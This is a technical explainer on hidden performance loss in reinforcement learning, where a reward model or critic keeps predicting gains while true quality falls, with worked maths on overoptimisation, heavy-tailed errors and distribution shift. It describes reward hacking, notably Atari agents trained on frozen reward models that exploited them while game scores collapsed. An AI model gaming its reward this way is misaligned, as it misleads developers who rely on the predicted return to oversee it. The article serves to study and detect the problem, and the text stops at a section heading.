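# Hidden performance loss when a learned reward predictor overestimates a degraded policy

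## Predicted return, true return and the loss between them

In reinforcement learning, a hidden performance loss occurs when an agent gets worse at its task while a learned estimate of its performance holds steady or rises. Developers judge progress by that estimate and the training procedure optimizes it, so nothing in ordinary training stops the decline. The problem can arise wherever people cannot directly measure what they want and train a neural network to predict it instead. For example, no formula exists for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers routinely train a network to predict human judgements of helpfulness, then train the chatbot to score well on that network.

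### The agent and its true return

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that acts on an environment, receives an observation in return, and uses it to choose its next action. The agent chooses according to its policy, π, which is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Actions earn numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy to maximize their sum.

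Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy flips the heater on and off at random. After many rounds of trial and error it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The total reward from one run is the return. Chance affects each run, so the useful quantity is the average over many runs:

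J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over runs of policy π. The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. J is the true return if the rewards measure what the designers care about.

For the thermostat, a thermometer is enough to measure J. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the action is a complete answer, and each answer earns a single undiscounted reward. J is then the average real quality of the chatbot's answers, which no instrument can measure directly.

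### The reward model

Developers substitute a reward model, a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. They usually train it on comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, or two short clips of an agent at work, and picks the better one. To turn these picks into scores, most developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

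P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises an item's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. The network scores both items in each recorded pair, and the penalty is −log P(chosen item preferred to rejected item). This penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen item leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

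Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same formula for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Each clip lasted 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and its score was the sum of the rewards the network predicted for its frames. Their largest set of labels held 6,800 comparisons.

The reward-model return, Ĵ(π), is the average total score that the reward model gives to a policy's behaviour. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Ibarz and colleagues treat the scale as arbitrary too. They rescale their reward model's output every 100,000 steps, and they count the model as perfectly aligned if multiplying its rewards by one constant and adding another gives the true rewards. Subtracting J from Ĵ therefore requires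 putting them on a common scale first, for instance by matching them on a few policies whose true return is known. The numerical examples below assume a common scale.

A more serious difficulty is that the reward model is a stand-in for the true reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), using it tacitly assumes that the same policy is optimal under both. The survey adds that developers fit the reward model to comparisons of behaviour but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. As the agent learns, it starts to behave in ways unlike any the annotators compared. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, warn that machine learning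 models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on.

A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy produced the answers that people compared. This can happen when a group of annotators mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers will then generally differ from the one that would best fit a later policy's answers, so measuring the error Ĵ − J for one policy does not establish it for the next.

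### The critic

Many agents have a further network, the critic or value function, which forecasts the total reward still to come. The forecast can start from a state, V̂(s), or from a state and an action, Q̂(s, a). The quantity it aims at is

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … , starting from s_t ].

In the simplest form of training, the critic learns to forecast the rewards that the agent goes on to collect from each state. In Lambert's example, the reward model gives a finished answer 0.73, and the critic's forecast rises from 0.45 early in the answer to 0.73 at its end. The training algorithm uses the forecast as a baseline, raising the probability of actions that earn more than the forecast and lowering the probability of those that earn less.

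Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long a standard algorithm for training chatbots, needs a critic. Group relative policy optimization, a later variant, drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. When a method has a critic, averaging the critic's predictions over the starting states gives V̂(π), an estimate of the policy's return.

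When the rewards come from a reward model, the critic learns to predict that model's scores. A perfect critic would therefore output Ĵ, regardless of J.

### Splitting the gap

Either estimate, V̂ or Ĵ, can serve as the predicted return. The overestimation gap is the predicted return minus the true return, for one policy. For an agent with both a critic and a reward model, the total gap splits in two:

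V̂ − J = (V̂ − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − J)

The term V̂ − Ĵ is the critic's error in predicting the scores the policy will receive from the reward model. The term Ĵ − J is the reward model's error in estimating the true return. If the critic predicts 13, the reward model's scores average 12, and the true return is 6, the total gap is 7, of which the critic accounts for 1 and the reward model for 6.

The two errors are found in different ways. Anyone who can run the agent can check the critic without human judgement, by letting the policy act, adding up the reward model's scores and comparing the total with the critic's forecast. Checking the reward model requires some independent access to the true return J, and the reward model was trained because such access was lacking.

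The thermostat's reward is correct by construction, so Ĵ equals J and any gap comes from the critic. For a chatbot trained without a critic, the whole gap comes from the reward model. When a system uses both networks, their errors can cancel. If a policy has Ĵ = 12 and J = 6, and the critic predicts 6, the reward model overestimates J by 6 and the critic underestimates Ĵ by 6, so the total gap is zero. A small total gap on a single policy is therefore weak evidence that either network is accurate.

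Agreement between the critic and the reward model is also weak evidence, because the two are hardly independent. Lambert notes that the critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, a practice that dates from OpenAI's early chatbot model InstructGPT. The critic then trains on the reward model's scores.

### What counts as a hidden loss

Write P for the predicted return, and let π₀ and π₁ be an earlier and a later policy. The change from π₀ to π₁ contains a hidden loss if

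J(π₁) < J(π₀) and P(π₁) ≥ P(π₀).

The loss is J(π₀) − J(π₁), the fall in true return. For example, a policy might start with a true return and a predicted return of 10. After further training, its true return is 6 and its predicted return is 12. The true return has fallen by 4, but the developer sees a gain of 2. The overestimation gap has grown from 0 to 6, which is the real fall plus the apparent rise. A hidden loss widens the gap by at least the size of the loss, but the gap can also widen without a hidden loss, and not every loss is hidden.

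| Change of policy | True return | Predicted return | Overestimation gap | Hidden loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 → 6 | 10 → 12 | 0 → 6 | Yes, of 4 |
| Loss that the prediction also shows | 10 → 6 | 10 → 7 | 0 → 3 | No |
| Gain smaller than predicted | 10 → 11 | 10 → 15 | 0 → 4 | No |
| Constant overestimate of 5 | 10 → 6 | 15 → 11 | 5 → 5 | No |

A prediction that drops from 10 to 7 understates the damage but moves in the right direction, and a developer who sees it will probably investigate. Optimisation failures often look like this. Ibarz and colleagues separate two causes of bad performance: a reward model that does not fit the data and an agent that fails to maximise the learned reward. The second cause produces a low Ĵ, which the developer can see. The distinction between visible and hidden loss is less sharp in practice than in the definition. A predicted fall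 from 10 to 9.9 technically counts as visible, but a developer who averages over a few hundred runs might well attribute it to noise.

The policy whose true return rises to 11 falls short of its predicted 15, which is a problem for anyone who planned around the forecast. It is still the better of the two policies, and a developer who chose by predicted return would choose correctly.

A reward model that overestimates every policy's return by 5 still ranks the policies correctly. Reward models trained on comparisons generally have some constant offset, because comparisons do not determine the constant, and it is harmless as long as it is the same for every policy. But if the model adds 5 to the reward at each step, a policy that prolongs its episodes gains more from the offset, and the ranking can change. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal this error, because the offset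 cancels.

The definition uses only the direction in which each quantity moves, so it doesn't require J and P to share a scale, as measuring the size of the gap would. The result also depends on which two policies one compares. Suppose J goes from 10 to 14 and then to 11 over a training run, while Ĵ goes from 10 to 15 and then to 18. The final policy is an improvement of 1 over the starting policy but has a hidden loss of 3 relative to the midpoint. This pattern, in which training keeps raising the estimate after the true return has begun to fall, is called overoptimisation. Lambert describes it as a recurring pattern in chatbot training, where the run "looks healthy" while quality on outside tests peaks and then declines.

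Whether the loss is visible also depends on which predictor is used. If the reward model's scores fall and the critic is slow to catch up, V̂ will not show the loss, but a developer who plots the average score will see it in Ĵ.

### Who can see the loss

Suppose a developer has only the predicted returns, which rise from 10 to 12. The true return may also have risen from 10 to 12, or it may have fallen from 10 to 6. The developer can't tell which from the scores and forecasts, however detailed the logs, because both cases can produce the same scores and forecasts. The critic's forecasts may become more accurate even as the true return falls, since the critic's target is the reward model's score. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases either. It makes high-scoring answers more probable in both, so it may move the policy further in the direction that caused the loss.

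Detecting the loss requires information about the true return J that doesn't come from the reward predictor. People can read a fresh sample of the agent's answers. Leike and colleagues recommend that users keep giving feedback while the agent trains, partly so that they can spot and correct exploitation of the reward model. Developers can also run evaluations that were not used in training. Both methods take time and cover only part of what the agent does, and human readers can miss faults they are not equipped to judge.

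Researchers study this problem on tasks with a gold reward, which is a game score or a stronger reward model that stands in for the true reward, and they keep it from the agent. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score on the game screen so that it could not leak into the learned reward. Because they could still see the score themselves, they observed predicted reward climbing as the game score collapsed in runs with a frozen reward model. An agent that produces this result by exploiting flaws in the reward is reward hacking, but the definition of a hidden loss does not depend on its cause.

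### KL divergence and best-of-n

Experiments on hidden losses need a measure of how far optimisation has taken a policy from where it started. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a prompt x, a new policy π and a starting policy π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with answers y drawn from π.

To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new policy favours answers that the old one almost never gave. Researchers often loosely call it a distance, although swapping the two policies generally changes the result. It can be computed without knowing J and measures only how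 far the policy has moved, so a policy with a large divergence may still have improved.

Training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, to keep the two close. In PPO, as Lambert explains, the critic predicts the return after this penalty. Anyone who calculates V̂ − Ĵ for such an agent should first subtract the same penalty from Ĵ, or the penalty will look like critic error.

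Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model. It samples n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The network's weights never change, but the procedure is still a policy, with its own J, Ĵ and KL divergence. Many papers give that divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse answer only when all four samples are the worse one, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true value cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the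 n samples are unlikely to contain repeats.

In best-of-n sampling, Ĵ can never fall as n grows, because the highest of n + 1 scores is on average at least as high as the highest of n. Any drop in true return as n grows is therefore a hidden loss.

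## Why optimisation turns estimation error into a loss

Optimising a policy against a reward model can go wrong even when the model is right on average. Optimisation favours whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from real quality or from overestimation. If the errors are independent noise without very long tails, the resulting policy is good, but its score overstates how good. The true return falls only if the errors have very long tails or depend on what the policy does. Training tends to bring out behaviour-dependent errors because it moves the policy towards behaviour that is rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

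### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone must choose among three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2, because more estimates give more chances of a large overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

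The effect shrinks when the options differ in real value, because errors then change fewer of the choices. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the paper's original figures for this case too small (it gave 0.22 instead of 0.54).

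In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for how the estimates scatter around them. Bayes' rule then turns each estimate into a posterior mean, which pulls unusually high estimates down, and the analyst ranks the options by posterior mean. If both distributions are right, the disappointment disappears on average, but they are hard to get right. One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a popular summary of the paper, objected that it isn't obvious what prior to use. For a reward model, the size of the error on new behaviour is usually unknown too.

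The curse distorts the forecast but does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, a point stressed in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, by a statistician who studied the same bias independently in 2007. In the example, all three options were worth zero, so no choice was better than another.

Best-of-n sampling applies this procedure to n answers. Gradient-based training is less direct, but it also raises the probability of answers that score above the baseline, whether they score high because of quality or error. Q-learning gives its critic the same bias, because its training targets take the maximum over several estimated action values.

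### Gaussian noise: disappointment without decline

Write X for the true value of an answer and Z for the reward model's error on it, so that the score is S = X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normal, both with mean 0. The average true value of answers that score s is then

E[X | S = s] = k·s, where k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The covariance of X − kS with S is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the definition of k. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − kS has an average of 0 at every score. The average of X at a score of s is therefore ks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this result and shows that it holds approximately for noise of any shape that stays within a narrow band.

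If true values and errors both have variance 1, k is one half, and an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Best-of-n sampling then gives:

| Answers sampled, n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The overestimation gap grows with n, but the true value grows as well, so there is no hidden loss. This holds even for a much noisier reward model. With an error variance of 9, k is 0.1, so nine tenths of every apparent gain is error, but the other tenth is real. Because k can't be negative, more optimisation against independent Gaussian noise never makes the expected true value fall. Gao and colleagues used this to interpret their experiments, in which the true reward rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or the reward model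 was failing in some other way.

Smith and Winkler's correction gives the same formula for a normal prior. In this case, it corrects the forecast but multiplies every score by the same k, so the ranking and the chosen answer stay the same.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are not. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary.

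El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a case in which the true values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the scores contain an independent error that follows a power law. A selector keeps only the options that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. In the example they plot, the errors' standard deviation is 256 times smaller than that of the true values, so the correlation between score and true value is about 0.99999. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining options climbs towards 1 and then falls sharply back to 0.5, the average with no selection. Once the threshold exceeds what a perfect option with an ordinary error could score, only options with rare, enormous errors clear it, and those errors fall on poor options almost as often as on good ones.

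With exponential errors, the average true value instead rises to a plateau. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, selection keeps raising the average, because the highest scores then come mostly from high true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rough rule for errors with thick tails, that selection can become counterproductive once it keeps a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. For a correlation of 0.99, the fraction is 14%, about as selective as choosing the best of seven.

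Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to prevent this kind of failure, assuming that a policy close to the starting policy will stay where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails when the starting policy's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean. In that case, for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below ε.

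The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high score t, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t for some constant c, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The answers above t each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ].

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression approaches zero as t increases, while the gain in score remains.

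Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t from 1 upwards, which gives it an average score of 1.5. Let c be 10 and t be 1,000. The new policy scores above 1,000 once in 100 answers, compared with once in a billion for the starting policy. Its average score is about 16.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising t to 100,000 leaves the average about the same and reduces the divergence to 0.0024 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same construction would give a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t further would not reduce it.

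Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of scores to language models. This works because a language model writes by appending tokens, so each choice has only one possible result, and because the reward depends only on the finished text.

If true quality has a light tail, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the starting policy must also have nearly the same true return. The predicted return can therefore grow without limit while the true return ends up no better than it started. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem describes gains that vanish and doesn't predict a fall below the starting point. But if an intermediate policy had really improved, a return to the starting level loses the whole improvement, and the high predicted return hides that loss.

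The paper also proves a more reassuring result. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true return of the optimal policy without bound.

### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues say that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might instead reach ones with a large divergence and a high true return. They think a fixed cap on the divergence makes the bad outcome more likely, because a policy at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. But when training relies on sampling, the policy must produce an exploit before training can make that exploit more common. An answer that the starting policy gives once in a billion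 tries would probably never appear in an ordinary training run, unless the policy reached it through a series of less extreme answers.

There is also little evidence that real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on chatbot text looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

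Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chatbot and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence against the heavy-tail condition for those two models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

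A reward model's scores may not have a single tail shape. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found wide variation between prompts. The paper uses "heavy tail" differently from the theorem, to mean many answers close to the maximum of a bounded score, so its estimates don't test the theorem's condition. They still suggest that a test which pools many prompts could miss differences between them.

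A model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. The theorem still matters in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. Developers can rule this out by clipping the reward, but clipping has a drawback when real outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its rewards were clipped.

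Independence seems the most doubtful assumption. The theorem on KL divergence and heavy tails doesn't need it, but the reassuring result for light tails does, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. Light-tailed, independent errors can't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so the errors behind the decline were probably not independent of quality. They also note that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had them. Dependence is the more natural explanation, because a reward model learns from features of the text, such as length or tone, that are also related to how good the text is.

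### Errors that depend on behaviour

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to the reward model failing outside its training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The error is small for answers of ordinary length and grows as the policy exploits it.

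Dependence can cause a loss even when errors are normal and average zero, because the error variance may differ between answers. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model gives an unfamiliar answer a score of 3, with an error variance of 4, and a familiar answer a score of 2, with an error variance of 0.25. The factor k is 0.2 for the unfamiliar answer and 0.8 for the familiar one, so their expected true values are 0.6 and 1.6. Choosing the higher score therefore selects the unfamiliar answer and loses 1 point of true value on average. The Bayesian correction would change the choice as well as the forecast here, but applying it requires knowing both variances.

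A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up a similar case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an accurate label and held 50 coins. The other nine held 45 each, and their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest label among the nine was 60, so a person who trusted the labels would have chosen a box with five fewer coins than the best one.

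Errors can also rise or fall with quality itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the Gaussian analysis to a true value and an error with covariance c. The factor becomes

k = (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

k is negative only if c is below −Var(X), so that the errors more than cancel any difference in quality. This requires the errors to vary more than the true values, which Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude by assumption. For example, if Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and c = −1.5, then k is −0.25, and true value falls by 1 point for every 4-point rise in score. Such a reward model would score worse answers higher from the start, and its developers would probably notice when they tested it.

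A reward model that is accurate on most answers and erratic on some bad ones is harder to catch. The following example adapts one from Kwa and colleagues. True values are normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right except on answers with true values between −3 and −1, where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A policy keeps only the answers that score at least t:

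| Lowest score kept, t | Average true value of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| no threshold | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 |

The policy improves at first but ends up well below where it started, even though every answer it keeps at the end scores 4 or more. About one answer in 32,000 has a true value above 4, while about one in 1,900 is a bad answer whose score an error has raised above 4. As the threshold rises, excellent answers become rare faster than bad answers with inflated scores do. This happens even though no distribution in the example is heavy-tailed and the errors average zero at every level of true value.

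If the error also has heavy tails, the loss has no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but a thicker tail where the true value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity.

### How optimisation changes the distribution

In these examples, the predictor's errors exist before optimisation begins, and optimisation changes how often the policy encounters them. A simple bound relates the error measured on training data to the gap for a later policy.

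Suppose the training answers come from the starting policy π_ref, as they usually do, and write e(y) for the reward model's error on answer y, its score minus the true reward. For a single prompt, the overestimation gap of a policy π is its average error. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref(y) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ π(y)·e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · e(y).

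The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, which measures how many times more likely the new policy is to give an answer than the starting policy was. Let W be its largest value over all answers. Replacing each ratio by W and each error by its absolute value can only increase the sum, so

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ W × (mean absolute error on the training distribution).

The bound requires π_ref to assign nonzero probability to every answer that π can produce. Language models meet this condition because they assign nonzero probability to every text.

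For best-of-n sampling, W is at most n. The procedure can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's original probability. The largest gap the bound permits is therefore proportional to n.

### A worked example with two regions

Suppose the answers to a prompt fall into two regions. Region A contains 99.9% of the training data, and its answers have a true and predicted reward of 1. Region B contains the other 0.1%. Its answers have a true reward of −4, but the reward model predicts 6. The error is 0 in region A and 10 in region B, so the mean absolute error on the training distribution is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

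The starting policy gives answers in the same proportions as the training data. Its predicted return is 1.005 and its true return is 0.995, so the reward model looks very accurate. But region B has the higher predicted reward, and optimisation moves the policy there.

| Share of answers in region B | Predicted return | True return | Largest density ratio, W | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
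| 0.1% (starting policy) | 1.005 | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −1.5 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6 | −4 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

The policy that gives half its answers in region B has a predicted return of ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5 and a true return of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−4) = −1.5. Its predicted return is about 2.5 higher than the old policy's, and its true return is about 2.5 lower, so the gap between the two has grown from 0.01 to 5. The new policy is 500 times as likely as the old one to answer in region B, so the bound is 500 × 0.01 = 5, which equals the actual gap. The KL divergence is ½ log(0.5/0.999) + ½ log(0.5/0.001), or about 2.8 nats.

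Best-of-n sampling reaches this policy at n = 693, where the chance that at least one sample falls in region B is one half. The usual formula for best-of-n gives a KL divergence of 5.5 nats, but this is only an upper bound.

A KL penalty makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction. For a penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This policy puts 1.2% of its answers in region B with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. In this example any movement towards region B is harmful, so the best penalty is strong enough to prevent optimisation altogether. But the predicted return rises as the penalty weakens, so a developer watching it would conclude that a weaker penalty is better.

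The fault would also be hard to see in the comparisons used for training. If both answers in each pair come from the starting policy, only about 0.2% of pairs contain one answer from each region. That is about 14 pairs in a set of 6,800 comparisons, the size of the largest set that Ibarz and colleagues used. A reward model that got all 14 wrong would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

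More data from the same policy may not fix the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers generally won't produce the best fit for a later policy. In the example, a network that must be wrong somewhere can be badly wrong in region B with very little effect on its training objective. To address this, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with importance weights, which weight each comparison by its density ratio.

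### What low test error does and does not show

Low test error is still informative about policies that have changed only a little, as measured by the density ratio. If the mean absolute error is 0.01 and no answer has become more than twice as likely, the gap between predicted and true return is at most 0.02. An increase of 0.1 in predicted return would then be safe to accept as a real improvement.

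For a policy with W = 500, the same test error guarantees only that the gap is at most 5, and the actual gap may be much smaller. A reward model that overestimated every answer by 0.01 would have the same test error as the one in the example, but its gap would be 0.01 for every policy. Because the test error is an average, it does not distinguish a small error everywhere from a large error in one rare place. Optimising against the uniformly wrong model would be harmless, whereas optimising against the one in the example would be disastrous.

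In practice W is hard to measure and can be enormous. The probability of a text is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes multiply. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, therefore work mainly with an average ratio in place of the maximum. Let C be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from the new policy, and let ε² be the mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

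Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ √(C·ε²).

In the two-region example, C is about 250 and ε² is 0.1, so this bound is also about 5. C can be moderate even when W is extremely large.

Some dependence on the density ratio is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model, there are cases in which the result falls short of a better policy by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), where C is now a limit on the average ratio for that better policy. They also prove that, at a fixed reward-model error, there are cases in which the shortfall of best-of-n grows roughly as √n. A better way of using the scores can avoid some of the loss that best-of-n causes, but a low average error still doesn't guarantee a small loss.

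The KL divergence cannot replace W. In the heavy-tail example, a divergence of only 0.15 nats occurred with a density ratio of 10 million. A small divergence does limit the growth of the gap if the errors have a known range. For errors between 0 and 10, as in the two-region example, a standard inequality gives a limit of 10 × √(KL/2), which is 1 point at 0.02 nats. At 2.8 nats the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 10, the most the gap could grow with errors in that range.

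A large test error does not necessarily lead to a loss either. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n picks. The paper instead measures how often the reward model misjudges which of two answers is better. It shows that best-of-n is optimal when this error is low, but that reward hacking can still occur when n is large.

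All of these bounds use the true average error over the training distribution, but developers have only an estimate from a finite test set. In the two-region example, a test set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none from region B, in which case the measured error would be exactly zero. The test labels can also be wrong because, as Gao and colleagues note, annotators may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If annotators like the answers in region B, a larger test set will make the reward model's mistake look correct.

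## Experiments with learned reward models

The bounds in the previous section limit how large a hidden loss can be, but they don't determine how large it usually is. Researchers have measured it by comparing the predicted return with a gold reward or human ratings. In most of these experiments the true return rises at first, and in many it later falls while the predicted return keeps rising.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

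An early, clear case comes from the nine Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues studied in 2018. They normally trained the agent and the reward model together in a repeating cycle. The agent played, an annotator compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged set of comparisons. In a separate test, they froze the reward model from their best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

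Training a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model did not lead to significantly better scores in any game, although having good feedback from the start should make learning easier. Scores were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent found behaviour that the frozen model rated highly but the game did not reward. The predicted return rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game, so they are good evidence that this can happen but don't establish how often it does.

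A program supplied the labels by comparing the clips' true game scores, so human error can't explain the collapse. The reward model wasn't obviously bad either. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model trained on such labels tracked the game score well when Ibarz and colleagues tested it on the behaviour of a successfully trained agent. But the new agent started from scratch and presumably reached situations that the old comparisons barely covered.

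Fresh labels corrected the exploits because the annotator compared clips drawn at random from the agent's latest play. If a share f of those clips show an exploit, a share 2f(1 − f) of random pairs contain one exploiting clip and one ordinary clip. That is 0.2% of pairs when f is 0.1%, 18% when f is 10%, and 50% when f is 50%. As the agent relies more on an exploit, more new comparisons count against it, and the next round of reward-model training lowers the exploit's score. If the reward model is frozen, an exploit can take over the agent's behaviour without producing any new comparisons.

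New labels correct the reward predictor late, since the exploit must become fairly common before many of them cover it. When Ibarz and colleagues trained online, they saw the game score fall temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback. The correction also needs an annotator that can recognise the exploit, which a program that reads the game score can always do.

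### The 2022 scaling laws

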